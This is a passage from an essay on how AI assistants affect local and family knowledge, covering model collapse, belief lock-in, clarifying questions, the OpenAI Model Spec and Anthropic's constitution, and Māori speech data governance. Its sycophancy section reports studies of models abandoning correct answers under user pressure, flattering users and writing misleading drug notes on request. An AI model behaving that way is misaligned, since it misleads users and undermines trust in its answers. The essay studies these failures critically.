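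Le assumes that everyone finds it equally hard to learn the answer themselves. The paradox weakens without this assumption, since those who find learning hardest gain from the AI. If people could also check an answer for a loss of 0.05, and look into the question themselves when the answer was wrong, the average payoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.93. Le hasn't tested either result with real users.

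### Where a village fits

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each person's context-specific knowledge belongs only to them and lasts for one period, because the next period brings a new situation. Much of what families and villages hand down doesn't fit neatly into either this category or the model's category of general knowledge. A family's knowledge of when to plant its own land isn't context-specific in the model's sense, because several people share it and it stays useful for years. It isn't general either, because it would mislead a farmer in the next valley.

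Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population in their model into "islands", and each island pools its general knowledge and passes it on only to its own later members. The debate about collapse tends to pass over this detail, but it is the model's closest match to local knowledge. We could treat a village as an island, with its own truth about its land. The law of motion would stay the same, with I as the size of the village.

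Small villages would then be the most vulnerable. If each person's learning adds 0.001 per period and Σ² is 1, a village of 500 would keep its stock of knowledge at 0.5, while a hamlet of 100 would settle at about 0.27 even if its members worked just as hard. A smaller community also has a higher tipping point, and its collapse becomes inevitable at a lower level of AI accuracy.

However, this reading weakens the case for better pooling. Merging islands always helps in the model because they are all studying the same truth. If the truth differs between valleys, combining their observations as if they came from one valley could make the answer worse for each. Pooling would then help only if the shared record included where each observation came from.

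### Models trained on their own answers

Assistants also learn from text that earlier assistants wrote. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting damage "model collapse". Peterson reproduces one of their examples, in which they trained each version of a small model on the previous version's output. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the first version wrote about architecture, but the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

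Le explains why rare material disappears first. Suppose a word appears once in a text of 30,000 words, and a program writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at random in the same proportions. The chance that the new text lacks the word is (1 − 1/30,000)^30,000, or about 37 per cent. For a word that appears ten times, the chance is about one in 22,000. Once a word is missing, it can't come back unless someone adds it from another source.

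Le tested this with simple language models that started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. After 12 generations without new human text, the model based on Darwin had lost four in five of its rare words. It kept about half of them when a tenth of each training text was new human writing, and 86 per cent when half was. When Le kept all the earlier training texts, the model lost no rare words.

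Developers can keep their old human text too, so a collapse like the jackrabbit one is a poor forecast for commercial assistants. It is better understood as a historical result about what happens when developers discard that text. Keeping the text doesn't solve the whole problem, though.

Developers usually select which text to train on, and Le found that selecting typical text speeds up the loss of rare words. A small pretrained model kept 5 per cent of its rare words after ten generations when it trained only on the half of its output to which it assigned the highest probability, against 57 per cent when it trained on a random half. In the Darwin experiment, a filter that favoured rare words kept more of them, but it also kept the errors around them. Filtering for text that looks normal may similarly discard a description of a village practice in an unusual dialect, although Le applied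 the filters to AI-written text.

Copies can also go out of date. Le trained models on the addresses of 2,000 fictional people, changing some in each generation. In one setup, 30 per cent of the text was fresh, each model built on the previous one, and 40 per cent of people moved each generation. The model gave an old address for 21 per cent of people, compared with at most 3 per cent for a model trained entirely on fresh text. A planting date from before the climate shifted could survive in the same way.

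Human authorship doesn't guarantee fresh information either. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article personally. An AI-text detector would pass the article, even though its content came from the model. Writers already copied the top search results before AI, but AI makes such derivative articles much easier to produce. In Le's experiment, text counts as fresh only if someone has found something out.

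*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how a decline in AI quality could leave people worse off even though each of them chooses sensibly. In its model, people work in pairs on a joint product, and AI saves effort but gets worse as more people use it. In one setting, when everybody does the work personally, each worker gets 4.5 units of benefit and spends 2 units of effort, a net gain of 2.5. Using AI takes only 1.5 units of effort, and people adopt it until half of them use it and its work is worth 3.5. At that point, switching to AI makes no difference to the user, who loses 0.5 of benefit and saves 0.5 of effort. But their partner also loses 0.5 of benefit, so the average net gain falls to 2.25.

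This result follows from two assumptions, that AI never does better work than people and that its quality falls as use rises. Assistants have improved as hundreds of millions of people have started using them, so the second assumption doesn't describe them well in general. It may be more accurate for local subjects, where little new text exists and a few copied articles could make up a large share of it.

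### When a belief returns as evidence

People and assistants could also reinforce each other's mistakes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines "lock-in" as a state in which some beliefs become dominant and hard to dislodge, whether or not they are true. In the paper's mathematical model, many people estimate the same quantity, and each makes a slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back, and people treat its report as independent evidence. Because the report already includes their own earlier beliefs, they count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the AI's reading of an X-ray.

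Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong. The group is certain to end up with a false estimate if

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product of the group size and the two weights above 1. If λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.2, the product is 2, and each trip from the people to the AI and back doubles the weight of existing opinion. New measurements then count for less and less, and the group grows more confident in whatever its early errors suggested. If the product is below 1, the errors fade and the group finds the truth.

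Having millions of users may not make it easy for an assistant to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues note that people and models probably give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows. Their model also assumes that people never talk to one another or check facts elsewhere. A farmer who sees the crop fail has evidence that didn't come from the AI, and the loop would continue only if the farmer gave that evidence far too little weight.

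Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy held an opinion on a contested topic and consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's opinions. After 200 rounds, opinions on one topic that had started in two camps were almost identical. Language models instructed to trust an authority may converge more readily than people would, so the simulation shows only that the loop can make opinions converge.

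The evidence from real users comes from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts, but in other cases it rose. A new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, so the timing of the drops can't show that anyone's beliefs narrowed.

### Would more models help?

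If every assistant learned from the same pool of text, using several different assistants might protect people from knowledge collapse better than using one. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this by dividing a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. Each model trained on its own share and then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled each group's output, divided it among the models again and repeated the process ten times. After each round they measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text.

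A single model did best at first because it had the most text to train on, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of four had the best average over the ten rounds. The 16 models began badly because each had so little text, then improved. When Hodel and West used a larger model and more text, the single model deteriorated more sharply and the advantage of having several models grew. Having several models still helped when a tenth of the text in each round was original.

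The results suggest that models trained on different material can correct one another's errors. But the material differed only by chance, because the researchers divided one collection of articles at random. No model specialised in a particular community's knowledge, and an average score for predicting Wikipedia could improve while rare knowledge disappeared. The models also started every passage from an opening in the original articles, so they were never completely cut off from the original text.

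Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models give similar answers, so the number of companies selling assistants is also a poor guide to how varied those assistants are. A village would benefit more from an assistant trained on what its own people had recorded than from another one trained on the same web pages.

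## Should an assistant ask what the user already knows, and when should it defer?

A village must create its own records before an assistant can be trained on them. A single user's knowledge is easier to reach because the assistant can ask. But questions take time and answers may be wrong, so the assistant needs a way to decide when to ask and how much the answer should change its advice.

### What a question can bring out

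People often leave out the details that matter most. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of help to seek. Some consulted one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who consulted those models named one less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than the control group. Many had told the model only part of the scenario. A model that asked for the rest might have closed some of the gap, but not all, because users also overlooked correct suggestions.

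Some people leave out family remedies on purpose. Foley, Steel and colleagues pooled earlier surveys in *Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers* (2019) and found that only about a third of people who used complementary medicine had told their medical providers. Some said nobody had asked, and others expected disapproval. Dennison's father took his oil in secret. In the lead poisoning case that Duan and colleagues described, doctors found the source only after they questioned the parents again. An assistant that asks whether a sick baby has had any home remedies could catch a danger that a standard answer about stomach upsets would miss.

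Asking may also keep people in practice. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students whose tutor behaved like an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse when they later sat an exam unaided. The other tutor gave hints that teachers had prepared and withheld the answer, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who never had AI. Skilled adults may lose practice too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed,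 so AI may not explain the whole drop.

There is also a moral argument for asking. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that people wrong a speaker when prejudice makes them give the speaker's word less credit than it deserves. An assistant may underrate a grandmother's word simply because few people like her wrote the text it learned from. But asking shows respect only if the family's answers can change the advice; otherwise, it wastes their time.

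### What a question costs

Many people consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, and being asked a question in return can feel like an exam. A rough calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. In the preference training example, 70 per cent of farmers should plant in May and 30 per cent in June. If the assistant tells everyone May, 70 per cent get the right month. If it asks first and every farmer can give a reply that settles the matter, everyone gets the right month, a gain of 30 percentage points. If only 40 per cent can give such a reply, the gain is 0.4 × 30, or 12 points. Asking is then worthwhile if the burden of answering is less than 12 per cent of the benefit of getting the right month. If 99 per cent of farmers should plant in May, the gain is at most one point, and the assistant should probably just answer.

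The calculation also shows why the assistant's choice of question matters, since more people can reply when asked about things they can see. A farmer who can't name the soil type can still say whether water stands on the field the day after rain.

An assistant can sometimes avoid the delay by answering in branches, for example May for fields below the dam and June for those above it. It can also give a provisional answer and ask afterwards, but that has a drawback. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut complete instructions into fragments and revealed them to models over several turns. Performance fell by 39 per cent on average across six kinds of task. Models tended to answer too early and then hold on to their first attempt. When the same fragments arrived in one message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions.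 An assistant that has asked a question should therefore build its answer afresh from everything it now knows, rather than patch the first version. (These were models from early 2025 and before, and newer ones may recover better.)

Questions can also intrude on other people's privacy. Someone who describes a grandmother's remedy may reveal what was wrong with her, and she isn't there to object. The user's answer may also be mistaken. Stating a wrong belief may make the user hold it more firmly, and models tend to favour whatever a user has stated. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that a user's mention of a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

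### Training assistants to ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues analysed conversation logs and found that language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request.

Preference training helps explain why assistants tend to answer rather than ask. A rater who compares an answer with a clarifying question usually sees only the conversation so far, so the answer looks more useful even if it would be wrong for the person asking. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question, let each of them reply to the clarifying question, and judged the answer that followed. Models trained on these judgements gave answers that matched what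 users had meant about 5 per cent better than models trained in the usual way, on a score that counts both missing and wrong answers. They also became 3 per cent more accurate at deciding whether a question was needed.

STaR-GATE, a method by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), trains a model on its own questions. One model plays a user with a written background and a task. A second, the questioner, isn't given the background and has to ask about it. A third has both the background and the task, and writes an ideal answer. The researchers keep the questions that raise the probability the questioner assigns to the ideal answer, train the questioner on them, and repeat the process. After two rounds, a judge preferred the new model's answers to the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

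A simulated user always knows the answer and never gets impatient, so the most useful result comes from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which also trained a model on simulated continuations of a conversation but then tested it with 201 people. They were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than users of the ordinary model and spent 10.4 per cent less time. So the extra questions didn't slow people down, at least on tasks such as drafting a document, where a wrong first draft wastes time. The result might well be the opposite for a quick question, such as how long to boil an egg.

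In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) gave models partial information about simulated patients and found that simply prompting them to ask for more made their clinical reasoning worse. Models did better when they first estimated whether they had enough information to answer, and asked only if they didn't.

### Letting the user answer first

An assistant can also ask for the user's own answer before showing its own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. People accepted bad suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation, but they still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs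 that helped them most. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard, which is a problem if the aim is to protect those who defer most readily.

People who commit to an answer first are less likely to change their minds, whether or not they are right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was accurate. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Similarly, a mother who has already typed that azarcon, a folk remedy containing lead, is safe may be harder to persuade than one who was about to ask.

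When a task calls for ideas rather than correct answers, the evidence favours letting the user think first. In *Timing Matters* (2025), Qin and colleagues had 60 people come up with ideas for a piece of writing. Those who used a language model from the start came up with fewer original ideas than those who worked alone first, and took less credit for the result.

A more promising design has the person and the AI each give their own assessment, then compares the two. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this design with 70 doctors. The doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. The difference between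 the two orders could easily be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, so the doctors added nothing measurable on these written cases. The design might be more useful for a farmer, who knows things about the field that no written case includes.

### Questions that draw out tacit knowledge

Asking "How did your grandmother make it?" may produce a thin reply, because people leave out what seems obvious and can't describe what they do by feel. A better approach is the critical decision method, a way of interviewing experts that the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed with firefighters and others in the 1980s. The interviewer asks for one real incident that was hard, goes through it in order, and then returns to each decision to ask what the person noticed, what a beginner would have done, and what would have changed their mind. A cook who can't state a rule for a sour batter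 may remember what was odd about the batch that failed.

Language models can ask questions of this kind. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model interview people about matters such as which articles they liked or when stealing might be acceptable, then predict their judgements on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people had written themselves. People also said the interviews took less effort and brought up considerations they hadn't thought of.

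Claims to have captured tacit knowledge need more care. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) used an AI interviewer in simulated companies to reconstruct undocumented facts about datasets. It recovered 94.9 per cent of them over 864 simulations. But every simulated employee could put the facts into words, so by Polanyi's standard this knowledge was unrecorded rather than tacit. An interviewer that did as well with people would still not have learned the knack of shearing a sheep, though it could at least record which cues a skilled person watches for.

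### Several traditions in one answer

When a user has no family method to report, an assistant can describe several. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this Overton pluralism, where one answer presents the whole range of reasonable responses. The paper distinguishes it from a model that a user can steer towards one outlook and a model whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. For the batter question, an Overton pluralist model would give a few regional methods together, a steerable model would give the Tamil method to someone who asked for it, and a model that matched the population would give the most common method most often.

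Assistants don't represent a range of views very well by default. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan and colleagues had about 1,200 Americans judge how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. The models averaged 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 means an answer represented every viewpoint in the sample. Most of the questions were disputed matters of opinion, where listing more views is often fairer.

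For practical questions, a list of traditions can mislead. An assistant shouldn't present azarcon, a folk remedy that contains lead, alongside rehydration salts as one of two traditions for treating a stomach upset. It can list different methods for planting rice, but a farmer can use them only if the answer includes the conditions in which each one works. If it lists four planting schedules without saying which suits a steep, dry valley, the user still has to work that out.

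### Remembering the user's circumstances

Stored memory would spare people from explaining their kitchen or their field every time, but mistakes can accumulate in it. The user may have moved or bought a new variety of rice, or the assistant may have saved a guess about them as a fact.

In October 2026 OpenAI added rules about this to its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The model should carry over preferences and corrections so that users needn't repeat them, and should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the previous one. For example, a user might say that she uses her grandmother's method for batter. If the model inferred from this that she prefers traditional remedies, it would be risky to apply that inference when her child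 has a fever.

Memory can also make an assistant more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people and tested models with and without this context. A summary of the user in the style of a stored profile had the largest effect, raising excessive agreement by 45 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A sensible memory for family knowledge would therefore hold facts (a kitchen at 18 degrees, a clay field, a stove that goes cold overnight) and leave out the user's opinions unless the user asked to include them.

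### Batter in a cold kitchen

Someone might ask an assistant why the batter for idlis, the steamed rice and lentil cakes eaten across southern India, won't rise in winter.

The default reply says that the batter needs 8 to 12 hours at around 30 degrees, in an oven with only the light on or an electric pressure cooker on its yoghurt setting, and that a few fenugreek seeds may help. The advice is correct, and a user in a hurry might prefer it.

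In the other version, the assistant first answers in one sentence that the batter is probably just cold and needs more warmth or more time. Then it asks how cold the kitchen gets at night and whether anyone in the family used to make this batter in winter. The user replies that it gets down to about 18 degrees, and that her grandmother used to stir in a cupful of the last batch, wrap the pot in a blanket and leave it beside the stove, without ever timing it.

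The assistant can now say which parts of the method will work in this kitchen. The cupful of old batter should help a lot because it adds many of the right bacteria at the start. Suppose these bacteria double every hour at 30 degrees and grow half as fast for every 10 degrees of cooling. Batter that takes 10 hours at 30 degrees would then take about 23 hours at 18. If the old batter raises the starting number tenfold, it saves 3.3 doublings, or about seven and a half hours at 18 degrees. The blanket is less useful because it only holds in heat the pot already has. The user's grandmother may have had a stove that stayed warm all night. If the user's own stove goes cold, she needs lukewarm water in the batter or a hot water bottle under the blanket.

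The assistant then states where it departs from each source. It tells her to ignore the usual 8 to 12 hours, because they assume a warmer room. It also advises her to put the batter in the fridge once it has risen, even if her grandmother didn't, and to take the next cupful only from a batch that smelled right. Finally, it asks how her grandmother knew when the batter was ready. The user remembers a test she had forgotten, in which her grandmother dropped a little batter into a bowl of water to see if it floated. This is a better guide than any number of hours.

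With one extra exchange, the user got advice for her own kitchen and learned why the old method worked, so she can adapt it if she moves. The assistant also didn't have to pretend that the blanket was essential.

### Agreement that tracks evidence

Sycophancy means agreeing with users whether or not they are right, so we can check for it by asking what would have made the assistant disagree. In the batter example, the assistant kept the starter because there is a reason to expect it to work and doubted the blanket because there was no such reason, so the second reply does more than flatter the user's grandmother.

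The same test works for evidence in general. The record of the grandmother who gave honey to ten babies without trouble would be about 18 times as likely if honey were harmless as if it poisoned one baby in four. But her record would be almost as likely if honey made one baby in a thousand ill as if it were harmless, so it should hardly change an assistant's advice. An assistant that respects her can agree that honey seldom hurts babies and still advise against it. If she repeats herself more crossly or mentions that she has raised six children, the advice shouldn't change, because her record still covers only ten babies.

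Models often defer when they should not. For *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three leading models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answer in the user's direction in 58 per cent of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent, or about one in seven. The 58 per cent figure exaggerates the problem, because a model that drops a mistake when challenged may be behaving well. Challenges that included citations caused the most changes from right to wrong, which suggests that the models were responding to the appearance of authority.

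*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would act on a claim they had the knowledge to reject. The researchers asked models to write notes telling people to avoid a branded drug and take the generic version instead, although the two were the same drug. OpenAI's GPT models complied every time, even though they could match the two names when asked. When the researchers invited the models to refuse and told them to recall the relevant facts first, the GPT models rejected 94 per cent of the requests and gave the right reason. With family remedies, it might similarly help if the assistant recalled what it knows about a powder before considering how fondly the user described it.

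Training an assistant to be warmer may make it less accurate. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models were especially likely to confirm a false belief when the user sounded sad. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, and that users rated the flattering answers as better. Training on such ratings can make models more flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' immediate feedback.

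Models can also fail in the opposite direction, by refusing to accept that the user holds a belief. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) told models that the speaker believed something and then asked whether the speaker believed it. GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent when it was false, because it tended to correct the false claim instead of answering the question. An assistant with this habit would be bad at recording a family's method. It needs to record that the grandmother believed the bare hand makes batter rise, and separately give its own view that most of the useful bacteria come in on the lentils.

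### When to defer, weigh or warn

On taste and custom the family should usually have the last word, because no evidence could show that a household's idlis are too sour or that it worships Laxmi in the wrong order. The assistant's job is to find out what the family does and help with that. If the autocomplete tool had asked the Indian participants what they did at Diwali before suggesting anything, it might have produced more specific details, such as cows, and fewer general statements about warm feelings, though nobody has run that experiment.

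On local facts, such as a planting date, the assistant should combine the family's answer with the general one, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. It rarely knows how accurate the family's answer is, but it can get some idea by asking how many seasons the answer is based on, whether the family could see how each one turned out, and whether anything has changed since, such as the variety or the rain. The assistant can then give a date and say how much it relied on the family's answer.

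Where a remedy can cause serious harm, the assistant should say so in its first sentence. If a parent mentions giving a child azarcon for teething, the assistant should reply that the powder can be mostly lead, that the parent should stop using it now, and that the child should have a blood test even if they seem well. It should ask questions afterwards, because other children may have had the same powder. The assistant can do this without insulting the grandmother who recommended it, and a parent who feels insulted may not come back to mention other remedies in the home.

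An assistant can defer more to a family when the family's view is the more cautious one. If a Simeulue islander asks whether to run for the hills after a long earthquake, the assistant should say yes, even if there is no official warning, because running has little downside. An assistant can also defer more when adults are deciding for themselves than when parents are deciding for a baby.

The case of Dennison's father is harder to classify because his decision mixed all of these. The oil itself may have been harmless, but putting off surgery was not obviously so. An assistant could have asked what he feared most about the operation, told him plainly the risks of waiting if the tumour was cancer, and suggested a biopsy and a firm date to reassess. It could also have told him to mention the oil to the surgeon. That would have left the choice with him without implying that the two sources of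 advice were equally reliable about tumours.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's current rules come close to this in places. Its 29 October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

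The detailed rules are more useful than the list of values. 日本時事新聞 reports that if a user has said they want to learn a skill and then asks the model to do the task for them, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing it over and working on it together. It also shouldn't answer a request for help with an unwanted lecture. In one example in the Spec, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait, because both ordering straight away and flatly refusing would break the rules. Someone who had said they wanted to learn their grandmother's batter and then asked for the quickest recipe might get a similar question.

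OpenAI also tries to keep the model from deciding too much for the user. The Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. In the case of Dennison's father, the model could warn about the tumour but not book the surgeon.

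To avoid sycophancy, a model should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear, according to Newsroom America. For example, a user who mentions a grandmother fondly has not asked for agreement. OpenAI had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in an August update, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

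Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, says that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to favour approaches that avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". It also wants Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. That rule would have helped the Cumbrian farmers, whose ministry was confident and wrong about the soil, but it would be dangerous in a model that misjudged the evidence, since official advice on lead and honey is right.

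The constitution is equally firm against flattery. Anthropic wants Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering empty validation, and counts deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a breach of honesty. Claude can still answer from within a tradition. It can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can still ask about that. By the same reasoning, it could explain what a Siddha practitioner would recommend for a cough, though Anthropic asks for more care with alternative medicine because the answer could do harm.

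Another passage describes something close to asking first. A person with a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear the odds that a treatment will succeed, so Claude may need to find out gently what they want to know. But Anthropic also allows businesses that build products on Claude to confine it to certain tasks or have it decline certain questions, but not to have it give false information that could deceive users or endanger anyone's health. A farming service could therefore probably limit Claude to official advice, and a farmer who asked about a neighbour's practice might get no opinion on it.

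These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers so obvious that they teach a model little about difficult cases. The lava cake example is easy because the user has stated both wishes and little is at stake. A man who trusts an oil, fears for his speech and may have cancer would make a better example.

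## Who should record and control local knowledge?

An assistant that asks good questions still learns only what its user can remember. If the woman with the cold kitchen had never seen her grandmother drop batter into water, no question could have recovered that test. Somebody has to record such knowledge while the people who have it are alive. But a record is easy to copy, and whoever copies it may sell it, patent something based on it, or repeat it without the conditions under which it is true.

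Leaving knowledge unrecorded is also risky. In 1995 the US patent office gave two researchers at the University of Mississippi Medical Center a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, which people in India had done for centuries. Under US law at the time, use in another country didn't count against a patent unless someone had published or patented it. An Indian government research council produced written evidence, including an old Sanskrit text, and the office cancelled the patent in 1997. A family that had only taught the treatment by word of mouth would have had no written evidence to submit.

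India built the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library, which translates remedies from the country's written medical traditions, including Siddha, so that foreign patent examiners can find them. The examiners agree not to share its contents. But the library draws mostly on old texts, so it is unlikely to include a remedy that a vaithiyar, a Siddha practitioner, has never written down.

### Farming practices that nobody has tested

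SEVA has recorded more than 8,600 farming and animal-care practices from Indian villages, but its founder, Perumal Vivekanandan, told Aeon that getting them tested is hard. Until somebody tests them, cautious chatbot operators will leave them out.

Farmers can test practices themselves, without a university trial of each one. Van Etten and colleagues (2019) had farmers in Nicaragua, Ethiopia and India compare crop varieties on more than 12,000 of their own plots, with each farmer ranking only three. SEVA could similarly ask 100 farmers to each use a recorded pest remedy on half a field. If the remedy did nothing, the treated half would do better on 65 or more of the farms in fewer than one in 500 such experiments. This method works for practices that show a result within a season and do little harm if they fail. A remedy for sick cattle would need a vet's opinion first. Testing all 8,600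 practices this way would take 860,000 farm trials, so somebody would have to choose which ones matter most.

Once SEVA published a good result, anyone could use the practice, including a company that bottled the remedy and sold it in the next district. Publication would make the remedy harder to patent, but the company would still owe the village nothing.

### Te Hiku Media's speech tools

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, needed no university to check its records. Any fluent speaker of Māori can judge whether a program has correctly written down what somebody said. The station has archived its broadcasts since 1990, but it also needed people to read known sentences aloud, and it asked the elders first. Elders alone couldn't supply enough speech, so it opened the campaign to everybody. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000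 phrases, which came to more than 300 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. (The station uses NVIDIA's software, so the company has a reason to advertise the project.)

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe how the station's own staff improved the speech recogniser. Its training audio grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and its word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. That rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in a correct transcript. The station also switched to a newer type of model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra audio alone.

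The station's language specialists held back one new version of the model, despite its better score, until the team had fixed an error. Many native speakers in the far north say "h" where the spelling has "wh". Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one wrote *whakamua*, meaning "forward", as "haka mua", which makes no sense. The specialists would have accepted another new error, a confusion between two tense markers, because either marker gave a grammatical sentence.

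Leoni and colleagues suspected that the dialect problem came from the 930 hours of English audio they had just added, because an "h" sound usually goes with the letter "h" in English. They added about 90 hours of Māori speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between the two languages. This fixed the dialect problem and lowered the overall error rate further. The English audio had probably caused the model to lose a local pronunciation, and the overall error rate didn't reveal it. For example, suppose two words in every hundred contain the dialect sound, and a new model starts getting both wrong but corrects five others. Its error rate improves by three points, even though it now mistranscribes the dialect of the station's own listeners.

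The station's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that it had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence allows the data to be used only for the benefit of Māori. But the licence binds only people who accept it, and OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. Te Hiku's refusal therefore didn't keep Māori out of commercial models, but it kept the station's own archive under the control of people who can stop a model that garbles the dialect, which nobody at the station can do with Whisper.

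### Who speaks for a community?

Giving control to "the community" leaves open who acts for it. Taiuru, a Māori ethicist who praises Te Hiku's work, noted in a blog post that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest in speaking out about LionBridge, a company that collects language data, presumably because Te Hiku and the company wanted recordings of the same speakers.

Taiuru also retells a traditional story in which Māui traps a woman's voice in a calabash and refuses to give it back, and argues that a recorded voice is equally hard to recover. Researchers at the University of Waikato faced this problem after building a synthetic voice from a Māori speaker named Katipa. Even people close to Katipa struggled to tell it from the real one, according to Te Ao Māori News (2026). Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the university, chose not to release the voice publicly. He is discussing its guardianship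 with Katipa's three iwi, or tribes, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026). The tribes will have to agree among themselves. A Wellington company has donated a year of hosting and computing power, after which somebody will have to pay for them.

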